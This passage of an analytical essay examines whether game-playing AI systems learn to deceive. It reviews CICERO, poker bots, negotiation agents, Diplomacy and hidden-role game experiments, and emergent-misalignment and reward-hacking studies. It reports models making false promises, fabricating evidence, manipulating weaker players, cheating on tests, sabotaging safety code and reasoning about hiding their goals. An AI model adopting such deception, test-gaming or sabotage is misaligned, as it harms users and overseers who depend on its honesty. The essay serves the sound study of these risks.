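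The method could, however, help explain why CICERO broke its word. CICERO's message filter already calculated something close to the edge, since it scored a message by how well CICERO's planned orders would do against the listener's likely response. Researchers could calculate the edge for every promise CICERO made, using the best attack open to it at the time. If CICERO made promises more readily when the listener's trust would increase the gain from an attack, that would suggest its messages were creating chances for betrayal, even if it planned to keep each promise when it made it. Without this pattern, its broken promises would look more like ordinary changes of plan.

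## Whether training to win produces deceit

A program may mislead its opponents because training rewarded it for winning, because it copied people who mislead one another, or because its design made misleading play likely. The resulting games can look the same, but the remedies differ. More honest human examples would help if the cause is imitation, but if the cause is reward, systems trained to succeed at other tasks may start misleading people without any bad examples to copy.

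### Reward, imitation and design

| Program | Reward for winning | Imitation of people | Designers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus and Pluribus | Produced the bluffs in self-play | None | Methods that seek balanced play and ignore opponents' habits |
| DeepNash | Produced the bluffs in self-play | None | Changed rewards that steer towards equilibrium; inputs adjusted to curb inconsistent bluffs |
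| AlphaStar | Shaped its play after the imitation stage | Gave it its first strategy and kept later play close to human play | The decision to start from human games |
| CICERO | Shaped its choice of moves | Taught it to write messages and predict human moves | Messages based on planned moves; filters; hiding that it was a program |

The poker programs and DeepNash are the clearest cases, because they had no human games to copy. AlphaStar did learn from human games, so its record doesn't show whether any deceit came from reward or imitation. According to Brown and colleagues, its developers used those games to overcome the problem of exploration, which is that a program starting from random play seldom finds a good strategy.

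Even in poker, whether a program trained to win learns to bluff depends on the opponents its designers choose for training. In the earlier example with a pot of one chip, a bluff loses money against someone who always calls, so a program trained only against such players would learn never to bluff. Libratus and Pluribus learned to bluff because they practised against copies of themselves, which learned to fold some of the time.

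### What reward could have taught CICERO

Meta trained CICERO's language model to predict what people wrote in recorded games, and never rewarded it for winning. During play, Brown and colleagues prompted the model to write like a player in the highest of five rating groups, roughly the top 20%. It would therefore also imitate any habit those players had of reassuring people before attacking them.

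Some of CICERO's friendliness came from its designers. Before it wrote its first message of a game, they added two sample messages by Diplomacy experts to its conversation history. In one sample, Austria offers Germany a demilitarised border and says it always likes to see Germany doing well. Judges who compared 121 pairs of opening messages preferred the message written with such samples 73% of the time.

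CICERO received reward during self-play, in which its copies chose moves but did not talk. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that simulating conversations would have taken a great deal of computation, so they relied on the human records of moves, which already reflected what people had agreed in private. No copy gained territory by sending a false promise or lost an ally by breaking a promise. Self-play therefore couldn't have taught CICERO to lie, or that lying can backfire.

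The goal of winning can still explain why CICERO's planner dropped promised moves, and perhaps why its value filter let some reassuring messages through. But it can't explain how the language model learned to write a false promise. That must have come from imitation or error.

Park and colleagues take CICERO as proof that AI systems can "still unexpectedly learn to deceive" when people try to build honest ones. The evidence supports a much weaker claim. CICERO did break its word, but its messages were not shaped by reward, so reward could not have taught it to lie. Testing whether training to win produces deceit requires a program whose messages are shaped by reward.

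### When a false message pays

Game theory gives some idea of what such a test should find. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard theory of cheap talk, "Strategic Information Transmission". They asked how much a player with private information can convey when messages don't directly affect payoffs and the listener knows that the two players' interests differ.

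The simplest case is complete conflict. Suppose an attacker will strike either the north or the south, with equal probability, and a defender can guard only one. The attacker wins if it strikes the unguarded place. Before the attack, it sends the defender a message about where it will strike.

The attacker would always name the wrong place if the defender believed the message, and the right place if the defender assumed it was a lie. At equilibrium, the message carries no information and the defender ignores it. The attacker then wins half the time whatever it writes, so lying gains it nothing. If the defender believes the message 70% of the time, an attacker who always lies wins 70% of the time, until the defender notices.

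Poker is also a game of complete conflict, yet bluffing helps a player even against a perfect opponent because a bet, unlike talk, puts chips at risk.

Crawford and Sobel's main result concerns people whose interests partly agree. Suppose a scout knows an enemy's strength, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The general wants to send that many troops, but the scout would like 10 more, to be safe. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the number of troops sent and the number they wanted.

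The scout's exact reports can't stay credible. If the general believed them, the scout would add 10 to every figure, and once the general started subtracting 10, the scout would add more. But the scout can credibly say whether the enemy is "weak" or "strong".

Let *x* be the strength that divides the two. After hearing "weak", the general's best choice is the middle of the lower range, *x*/2. After "strong" it is the middle of the upper range, (*x* + 100)/2. An enemy exactly at the dividing line must leave the scout indifferent between the two words, so the number the scout wants, *x* + 10, has to lie halfway between the general's two choices:

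*x* + 10 = (2*x* + 100)/4, which gives *x* = 30.

The general therefore sends 15 troops after "weak" and 65 after "strong". If the enemy's strength is 20, the scout would like 30 troops, and 15 is closer to that than 65 is. The scout does best by telling the truth, though only vaguely.

The scout can convey more when its interests are closer to the general's. If the scout wanted only 5 extra troops, three ranges would be credible, and if it wanted none, it could report the exact number. If it wanted 25 or more, it could convey nothing. If the general takes exact figures at face value, the scout can easily exploit this by adding 10 to get the number it wants, except near the top of the scale.

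In this theory, lying helps a player mainly when listeners trust too much or adapt too slowly. But Diplomacy players are often unsure whether their interests agree on a given turn, so a sensible listener may believe an offer because most offers like it are sincere. An occasional false offer can then succeed, much as a bluff does.

### Negotiators that asked for things they did not want

Five years before CICERO, Facebook researchers including Mike Lewis, who later worked on CICERO, used reward to train the model that wrote the messages in a bargaining game. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players chatted to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

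A neural network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It then practised in 4,086 simulated conversations with a fixed copy of the imitation model, and the researchers rewarded messages that led to high scores. They kept the copy fixed because, when both sides kept learning, their language drifted away from human language. The strongest version also planned ahead by drafting 10 possible messages, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the message with the highest average score.

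In the published example of deceit, the program had two hats worth 5 points each, while the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It first offered its human partner the ball in exchange for everything else. When the partner refused, the program said it needed the hats and the partner could have the rest. The partner accepted, and the program scored 10 points to the partner's 6. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this, in which the program feigned interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a "compromise". They conclude that their agents had learned to deceive simply by trying to achieve their goals.

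This is better evidence than CICERO provides, because reward did act on the messages, but it is not proof. The program's messages never included a claim that it valued the books, and asking for everything is an obvious way to open a negotiation, even for a player who isn't planning a later concession. Lewis and colleagues do not report how often the imitation model asked for worthless items, so the habit may have come from the human examples, although they do say that people in those examples were generally honest. Comparing how often the imitation model and the reward-trained model opened with such a request would show how much reward added.

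The scores show how much the results depended on who was listening. They count failed negotiations as zero.

| Version | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| All three | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

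Reward training and planning together raised the average score against the imitation model by more than half. They did not raise it against people, because people walked away from so many negotiations. The full program scored slightly more than its human partners, who averaged 4.2, but only because both sides did badly.

Lewis and colleagues blame stubbornness more than deceit. The program tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked on a practice partner that could not learn. It also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human examples, such words usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the program had apparently learned to use them to help its offer succeed. People punished these tactics, which the program had learned by practising with that partner.

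### Breaking agreements until others punish it

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied punishment directly in Diplomacy. They started with programs trained for the version without talk and gave them a simple way to make contracts for the coming turn. In one set of games, two players could agree not to attack each other, and in another they could agree on the exact moves each would make. Programs that could make these contracts, and always kept them, won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't.

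The researchers then added programs that could break their contracts. The simplest ignored each contract as soon as it had agreed to it. A more capable one assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the best reply, which might be an attack. It won two to three times as often as the programs that always kept their contracts. Those programs were especially easy to exploit because they continued to treat a partner as reliable however often it broke its contracts.

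Two kinds of defence reduced the advantage. Some programs refused to make any more deals with a player that had broken a contract. Others, which Kramár and colleagues call sanctioning agents, went on to attack it. A sanctioning agent chooses the action with the highest *V<sub>i</sub>* − *V<sub>j</sub>*, where *V<sub>i</sub>* is its own chance of winning and *V<sub>j</sub>* is the contract-breaker's.

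Suppose one action would give the sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the contract-breaker 25%, while another would give them 18% and 15%. Before the betrayal, the sanctioning agent would choose the first. Afterwards, it would choose the second, lowering its own chance by two percentage points to lower the contract-breaker's by ten. When sanctioning agents outnumbered contract-breakers, a contract-breaker won much less often than a sanctioning agent.

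Finally, the researchers tested a program that kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds to make it win as often as possible against six sanctioning agents, running more than 40,000 games for each setting.

The best version kept 99.8% of its non-aggression contracts. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents, or about 14.5% of games compared with 14.3% if every game has one winner. In the few games where it broke a contract, it did so on average at turn 82 of about 101, and it won 53% of those games. That win rate is partly due to timing, since it waited until the others were weak.

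Kramár and colleagues wrote the rule for breaking contracts themselves and tuned only its timing, so the experiment doesn't show a program inventing deceit. It does show that the goal of winning favoured very little deceit once the victims could retaliate. Some deceit remained, though, and a player that keeps 99.8% of its agreements may still break the one that decides the game.

The defence is also fragile. Punishing a contract-breaker puts the punisher at some disadvantage, and Kramár and colleagues found that their sanctioning agents had some incentive to stop punishing or to break contracts themselves. They suggest that playing repeated games against the same opponents might help.

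### Reward in games with hidden traitors

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest, who have to find them by talking. The two sides' interests conflict completely, as the attacker's and defender's did, but here talk isn't worthless, because most speakers are an innocent player's allies. The innocent player doesn't know which ones are, and ignoring everyone would mean losing useful information, so a traitor can benefit by sounding innocent.

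In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to play a simplified *Among Us*. Four crewmates try to finish tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk and vote to eject a suspect. The researchers used no human games of *Among Us*, though the model had learned English from ordinary text.

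Rewarding crewmates only for winning and completing tasks worked poorly, because a win says little about which message helped. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained them to identify the impostor and added a reward for each message. Let *B<sub>t</sub>* be the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the real impostor after a message, and *B<sub>t′</sub>* the sum before it. The speaker's reward is:

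*r<sub>t</sub>* = *B<sub>t</sub>* − *B<sub>t′</sub>*

If Green is the impostor and a message raises three crewmates' estimates of that probability from 30%, 40% and 50% to 50%, 60% and 60%, the speaker receives a reward of 0.5, the sum of the three increases. The full method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reward training.

Impostors received the same reward with the sign reversed, so they gained when crewmates became less sure of the truth. They learned to accuse others in return and to copy the way crewmates talked, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games after the two sides had trained against each other for several rounds.

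The impostors' deceit is weak evidence about the effects of rewarding victory, because the researchers rewarded them directly for misleading other players. Impostors without this training also shifted blame, though less often. Sarkar and colleagues think these impostors were imitating crewmates who had spoken earlier in the discussion.

More surprisingly, the crewmates sometimes made up evidence, even though they earned their speaking reward by making others believe the truth about the impostor. This could happen because, under the reward formula, a crewmate who correctly suspects Green earns as much for an invented sighting as for a real one, if both are equally convincing. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game. They don't report how often crewmates made up evidence, so it isn't clear how much the reward increased it.

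In some early experiments, crewmates avoided the problem of lying impostors by staying silent. Only the impostor talked, and everyone voted out whoever had spoken. This won nearly every game at first, but would have failed against an impostor that also stayed silent. The researchers prevented this strategy by keeping one crewmate fixed during training.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) later tested reward for winning more broadly in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They trained a language model in six hidden-role games, giving it 1 point if its side won and nothing otherwise. The other players were models that did not learn. The results were erratic. In *Werewolf*, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. Only *Secret Hitler*, in which elections and policies give clearer evidence about who is on which side, had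 a reasonably strong final average, at 0.63.

The researchers also trained separate models for single roles in *Avalon*, where a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions. Only the model for the Assassin, an evil player who can win at the end by identifying a good player called Merlin, clearly improved. It did so by saying less, giving short, agreeable replies during the game and focusing on the final guess. The role seems suited to lying, but the model learned a form of concealment from being rewarded for winning. However, looking agreeable may also have helped it pass as a good player.

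Rewarding persuasion worked better. In *One Night Werewolf*, Zhang and colleagues trained models to play the Minion, who knows which player is the Werewolf and wants to protect them. They rewarded the model when other players voted for an innocent player it had picked. From the first 20 training steps to the last 20, the share of votes for its target rose by 28.7% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but by only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B, the weakest learner. The Werewolf's team also won more often with every model.

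The DeepSeek Minion's success comes close to meeting the intentional definition of deception. The Minion knew who the Werewolf was, and training reinforced messages that got other players to vote for someone else. But the researchers had asked for this behavior, and they counted votes rather than false statements.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with the innocent side. They rewarded a team of models for identifying the werewolves and coordinating votes, and its win rate in nine-player *Werewolf* rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained team then won 72% to 96% of its games against werewolves controlled by nine other models. Reward can make models harder to fool as well as more persuasive.

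### Are competitive social games the problem?

Park and colleagues write that deception is "especially likely to emerge" when developers train AI systems to win games with a social element, such as Diplomacy, poker or other tasks that involve game theory. They also cite the 2017 negotiators as an example.

The claim that training to win produces deceit fits poker and Stratego well. Those games reward misleading moves, and programs learned them without human examples. The claim fits less well where players use words. CICERO's language model was never trained on reward, and the 2017 study did not count instances of feigned interest. The clearest improvement in misleading talk came when researchers rewarded it directly.

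Saying that deception is "especially likely" in these games also requires a comparison, which Park and colleagues don't make. They collected examples of deception, which can show that it happens in these games but not how much more often it happens there than elsewhere. Their survey also includes the simulated robot hand that fooled human reviewers by hovering in front of a ball, although it wasn't competing with anyone. Its reward, like a bluffing program's, depended on how something looked to somebody else.

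That suggests a more precise version of their claim. Deception is likely when a system's reward depends on what others believe, a false belief is rewarded at least as much as a true one, and those it misleads can't find out or respond. This would also cover the crewmates who invented evidence against the right suspect. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that rewarding persuasion may increase a model's influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate.

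Competition can encourage language models to deceive. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models bid for invented contracts, then review the results and rewrite their own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after a revision, and its proposals contained more false claims. Reward changed only the instructions the model wrote, not the model itself.

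Before any revision, the models already made at least one false claim in 84% or more of sessions, even without permission. Competition therefore seems to have made them better at something they already did, although Ying and colleagues call this the spontaneous emergence of deception. The bidders also faced little risk, because the client, another language model, chose a winner from their public statements alone and the experiment ended before anyone had to deliver the work. A client who could check a bidder's record or refuse to hire it again would be more like Kramár and colleagues' sanctioning agents.

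More deception did not always help, either. In some of the longer contests, models won less often when explicitly permitted to deceive. Kimi's win rate against Qwen was 66% with permission and 80% without it. Even without permission, the models lied in most sessions, so this shows that lying too much can reduce a model's chances of winning, not that honesty improves them.

The best evidence that honesty can help a program win comes from Diplomacy. Programs that made contracts and kept them did far better than programs that made none, and programs that often broke contracts lost their advantage once enough other programs punished them. Even in Diplomacy, though, the most successful strategy was to be honest almost all the time and break an agreement when the other players could do little about it.

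Outside games, training a model to favour a business's financial interests doesn't necessarily make it lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes customer-service models that first had to show they knew what a customer was owed, then faced pressure to deny it. Training them with rewards that favoured the business did not measurably increase how often they lied, perhaps because some already lied often. Training them for honesty made them lie less. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that training with rewards over whole conversations also made models less deceptive. CICERO's developers could have tried the same with promises, at some expense, by running self-play with conversations and penalising each broken agreement.

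## Language models that lie in games, and whether this carries over to other settings

General-purpose language models can play a game from a written description of its rules, so researchers can see whether a model will lie to win before anyone has rewarded it for lying. Unlike CICERO, which could only play Diplomacy, the same model can also advise a patient or handle a refund, which lets researchers compare its honesty inside and outside games.

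### Private reasoning as evidence of intent

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, where the other players can't see it. The published transcripts of CICERO's deal with Germany against England contain no such reasoning. If a model writes that it will attack England, then promises to defend England, and then attacks, the simplest explanation is that it never meant the promise. A plan written after the promise shows only that the model had decided to break its word by then.

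However, the written reasoning may not be what produced the promise. CICERO's planned orders were an input to its messages by design, but a language model's reasoning is more text from the same model, and it may leave out whatever influenced the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

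Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest. If a model writes out a plan to deceive and then carries it out, that is much stronger evidence that it meant to deceive. It still isn't conclusive, because a model playing a ruthless leader may write the thoughts that such a leader would have in a novel. Researchers could test whether the plan affects the message by replacing it with an honest one before the model writes the message. If the false promise then disappeared, the original plan probably helped produce it.

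### Diplomacy between language models

In June 2025, the media and software company Every had language models play Diplomacy against one another. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 contestants, seven of which played at a time. Each model could send up to five private or public messages per negotiation.

According to Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025), OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns. In one game it led a coalition to stop Germany while secretly protecting Germany from elimination, then took the victory itself. Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat. Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Other AI Models Play* names Claude 4 Opus as the model that refused to betray anyone.

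These are highlights from dozens of games, so they are weak evidence of how often either model lied. The project's technical paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, counted broken promises for four other models, each of which played France in eight games. One language model picked out France's promises, and another judged whether France kept them in its next orders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises, the lowest rate, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, the highest.

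The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, but the paper's standard instructions don't tell the models to lie. They tell each model to win 18 supply centres, a majority, and to "expand aggressively". After each negotiation, the model must also record the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". Those records could help distinguish planned betrayals from other failures to keep a promise, but the judges that produced the broken-promise rates compared only messages and orders.

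Many of the promises may have been broken through incompetence. The four models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models understood which promises would hurt their own position if kept. A simpler explanation is that staying neutral mostly requires doing nothing, whereas to give support a model has to work out the order and write it correctly. The list of possible orders in the prompt left out support for other powers' units, and the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the orders that models gave in the benchmark games.

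Kimi broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini, and the kinds of promises each model made don't explain the gap. Kimi broke 49% of its defensive promises, such as non-aggression pacts, compared with 19% for Gemini. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

Kimi's private diary shows that one of its betrayals was deliberate, but not that Kimi was already planning it when it offered peace. Playing as France, Kimi threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew its armies. Italy did everything Kimi asked, but France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908, about a year and a half later. Kimi wrote in its diary that its army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and should now take Rome.

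Every's headline claim was that the models that did best had learned to lie, deceive and betray. "Learned" is misleading, since the models received no training from the games. The paper's figures also don't show that breaking promises improved a model's score. Kimi and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at opposite ends of the promise-breaking scale, but they scored 40.6 and 39.5 in the paper's benchmark, a difference well within the margin of error.

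A separate experiment did order models to lie. A model playing Turkey, which every other power treated as an enemy, had one round of negotiation to improve its relations, using one of six methods. Lying and apologising worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but lies succeeded only about 11% of the time. All the listeners were copies of Mistral-Small, so the result may reflect how easily that small model is fooled.

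### A game that requires betrayal

In 1950 John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker, a game for four players in which nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. The rules don't require anyone to lie, since two players can cooperate for a few turns without promising anything about later turns.

*So Long Sucker*, a January 2026 post named after the game, reports 162 games and 15,736 decisions by four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The models could record private thoughts with a tool, and the post counts 107 cases in which those thoughts contradicted what the model said in public. In one case, a model planned to ally with Blue against Yellow and later betray Blue, then told Yellow that they should work together.

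That example is close to a textbook lie. The total is harder to interpret because the post doesn't report how many public statements had a private thought to compare them with. GPT-OSS never used the tool in 146 games, so it could not have contributed any contradictions, however much it lied. The post concludes that GPT-OSS was "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talking without regard for the truth. This doesn't follow, because a player who keeps no notes may still know what is true.

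Gemini's usual trick required few outright falsehoods. Gemini offered to hold other players' chips "for safekeeping" in what it called an alliance bank, and later declared the bank closed. It won 90% of the longer games, which lasted about 54 turns, but only 9% of the short ones, which GPT-OSS dominated. A short test could therefore miss a model's ability to manipulate others.

The other 16 games were between four copies of Gemini. The alliance bank disappeared, and the copies repeatedly proposed a "rotation protocol" for taking turns. The post concludes that a model may behave well towards its equals and exploit weaker opponents. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes similar behaviour by Kimi, which bullied a small model but gave in to o3's demands. But Gemini may instead have dropped the bank because other copies of Gemini wouldn't be fooled by it. The post also reports that each copy won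 about 25% of games, but this isn't evidence of fair play, because the four copies must average 25% however they behave.

### Signals in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do (its signal) and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Payne placed signals and actions on a ladder from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000), but gave the models only verbal descriptions of the steps.

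Below 200 on the ladder, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and above 500, 60% did. Payne (2026) concludes in *Shall we play a game?* that Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Some of Claude's private reasoning supports this. In one passage Payne quotes, Claude expects its rival to count on continued restraint and writes that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

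The percentages are weaker evidence than that passage because they group turns by the action taken. A leader could announce conventional operations every turn and occasionally, at random, launch a nuclear strike instead. Its mild actions would always match its signals and its extreme ones would always exceed them, even though it had no plan to build trust.

It is also doubtful that the signals could hide an attack. Payne describes them in one passage of the appendix as the only communication within a turn, but writes in another that neither side saw the other's current signal until the following turn. If the second passage is right, the victim of a surprise attack learned of the false signal and the attack together, so the signal could only affect what the victim believed about later turns.

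In one of Payne's main examples, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of a game, then launched a nuclear attack on turn 19. Payne lists its signal as 725 and its action as 1,000. But GPT-5.2 chose 725, as it had announced, and a rule that simulates accidents raised the action to 1,000. So although the attack surprised its rival, GPT-5.2 did not break a promise.

Payne writes that the models attempted deception spontaneously. The rules allowed deception without requiring it, but the set-up made it an obvious option, because models chose their signals and actions separately and one leader was described in his profile as cunning and unpredictable. Some of the models' private reasoning repeats that profile. Claude referred to "my cunning and pragmatic nature", and Gemini used the profile's phrase "intuitive with bravado" to describe its style. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive style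 whichever leader it played, so the profiles can't explain everything.

Models that acted against their own signals didn't reliably win. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, the lowest rate of the three, and it won four of its 12 games against the other models, while Claude won eight.

### Choosing the liar's role, or being given it

In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) let models decide whether to take a dishonest role. They ran more than 1,000 five-player games with 12 models. Before each of three missions, every player secretly chose to be a cooperator, who tried to complete the mission, or a defector, who tried to sabotage it without getting caught. The researchers set the points so that defectors could expect to score more.

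Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20%. Yet Claude was the most successful defector when it chose that role, and it had the highest overall skill rating, while Gemini had the second lowest. A model's willingness to deceive is evidently a poor guide to how well it can deceive.

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to "outright lie", but their own classification of successful deception gives this little support. They had GPT-4o sort the defectors' statements into types, and it classed none as outright falsehoods for ten of the 12 models and at most 9% for the other two. The defectors mostly steered the discussion or shifted blame onto someone else.

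In Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game, players on the evil team know one another and must hide among the good players. Each night the lead evil player, the Demon, kills someone, and each day the players vote on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first and won about 92% of its games against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That figure includes games in which Astra was on the good team, so it reflects skill at catching liars as well as at lying.

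The individual games are better evidence of planning. In one, Astra's Demon was posing as the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. An evil teammate whispered "I'm expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse him. The villagers executed the teammate, a good player truthfully confirmed that he had been evil, and the Demon became the most trusted player. The accusation was true, but the whisper came before it, so the players almost certainly planned the deception.

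In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would secretly become the Demon if the current one died. It noted privately that the town "wouldn't have any way to know". It then joined the call to execute the Demon and added that if the game didn't end, the villagers should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. That player called this a "fair deal". The player really was the Saint, and executing the Saint makes the evil team win. Claude presented the game's continuation as proof that the Saint was lying, though it knew the game would continue because it would become the new Demon.

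This case comes very close to meeting the intentional definition of deception. Claude had written down the truth, argued publicly for a false conclusion and noted that the others couldn't check. The remaining doubt is whether the written reasoning produced the argument. The game had also assigned Claude a role that it could hardly play honestly, so its performance shows that it can deceive but not whether it would choose to.

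### Does the lying stay in the game?

When CICERO appeared in 2022, one commenter compared it to a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization that signs a peace treaty and then attacks depending on a die roll. The commenter thought that CICERO's ability was too narrow to carry over even to other versions of Diplomacy, and that calling it deception made little sense. Others in the same discussion were alarmed that Meta had taught an AI to deceive people.

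The commenter was probably right about CICERO, which only played Diplomacy, so the game had no other behavior to affect. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because a model that can keep a false story consistent through days of questioning in Blood on the Clocktower has the same ability when it negotiates a contract.

Having that ability doesn't mean o3 would use it. A tournament can reveal that a model is willing to lie, but only training can spread that willingness to other settings, because playing doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). So o3 did not become less honest by betraying its allies.

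Olson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a model's behavior in games is good evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. They borrow the idea of the "magic circle" from game studies, which is that people suspend their normal obligations to one another inside a game's rules. If models have picked this up from human writing, they may lie in Diplomacy but remain honest when doing ordinary work.

*LieCraft* provides a partial test, because it uses the same rules in ten stories. One is a fantasy quest. Eight have realistic settings, such as hospitals, insurance claims and policing, where defecting would harm patients or customers. The tenth, about a criminal gang, reverses the roles, so that defectors help the police. The table shows how often six of the models chose to cooperate, with the eight realistic stories averaged.

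| Model | Fantasy quest | Realistic stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 21% |

Across all 12 models, the average was 60% in the fantasy quest and 75% in the realistic stories. For most models, a game-like setting seems to make dishonesty more acceptable, and a test that used only the fantasy quest would have given a badly misleading picture of Qwen2.5. But the magic circle describes some models poorly. Gemini mostly defected whatever the story, and the two Gemma models defected more when the setting was realistic.

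Even the realistic stories included cards, points and votes, so the models may have treated all of them as games. A better test would give a model a real task, such as answering customers' emails, where lying would bring the same advantage as in the game.

### Narrow training that spreads

Olson and colleagues also found that altering the open models to stop them refusing harmful requests changed how they played. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often than the originals, with smaller changes for Qwen and Llama. They also won less often.

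Research on training has found much larger effects of this kind. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a set of selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

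The researchers then changed the users' requests in the training examples to ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The assistant's code stayed the same, but the disturbing answers almost disappeared. The trait that spread in the first experiment was apparently something like a willingness to harm the user, rather than the habit of writing bad code.

Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in a study of reward hacking, getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on tasks where those methods worked. One method made a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass.

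At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When they asked about its goals, it privately reasoned about hiding them about half the time.

The researchers reduced this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Daniel Tan and colleagues, who studied the technique separately in 2025, explain it with an example. Suppose every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish. The model can produce Spanish by following the prompt, so training is less likely to make Spanish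 a general habit. When the prompt is removed after training, the model answers in capitals but in English.

### How close the analogy is

Diplomacy's rules openly allow lying, so a lie in the game is more like the insecure code written for a class than the code that secretly harmed its user. If the analogy holds, training a model to win at Diplomacy should spread dishonesty to other settings much less than rewarding it for fooling its developers would. That would support the commenter who dismissed CICERO's broken promises.

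There are three reasons for caution. Inoculation prompting reduced the spread but didn't end it. It also relied on an explicit sentence in the prompt, whereas a model has to infer from a game's rules that lying is acceptable. Finally, the studies trained models to write bad code and cheat on tests, not to deceive another player in conversation. That kind of deception could spread more easily, because much of what these models do is conversation.

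Permission to lie might also carry over to other settings. A model rewarded for lying in Diplomacy could learn that it may lie in games, or that it may lie whenever it is competing with someone, such as when selling a used car. People can make this mistake too, as when Albert Carr drew a similar conclusion about business from poker.

Researchers could test whether lying carries over by training copies of one model to win at Diplomacy under different instructions. They would tell one copy that the rules allow lying, tell another that players must keep their word even though lying would still help it win, and tell a third nothing about lying. A fourth copy would train on the version of Diplomacy without communication, to show the effect of learning to win by itself. The researchers would then give every copy tasks outside games, some cooperative and some competitive, in which it could gain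 by misleading a customer or a supervisor. If the copy that was allowed to lie stayed honest with customers but the copy that lied against the rules did not, the game itself would not be the danger. If both became less honest in competitive tasks, openly allowing lies in a game would be a poor safeguard against dishonesty elsewhere.
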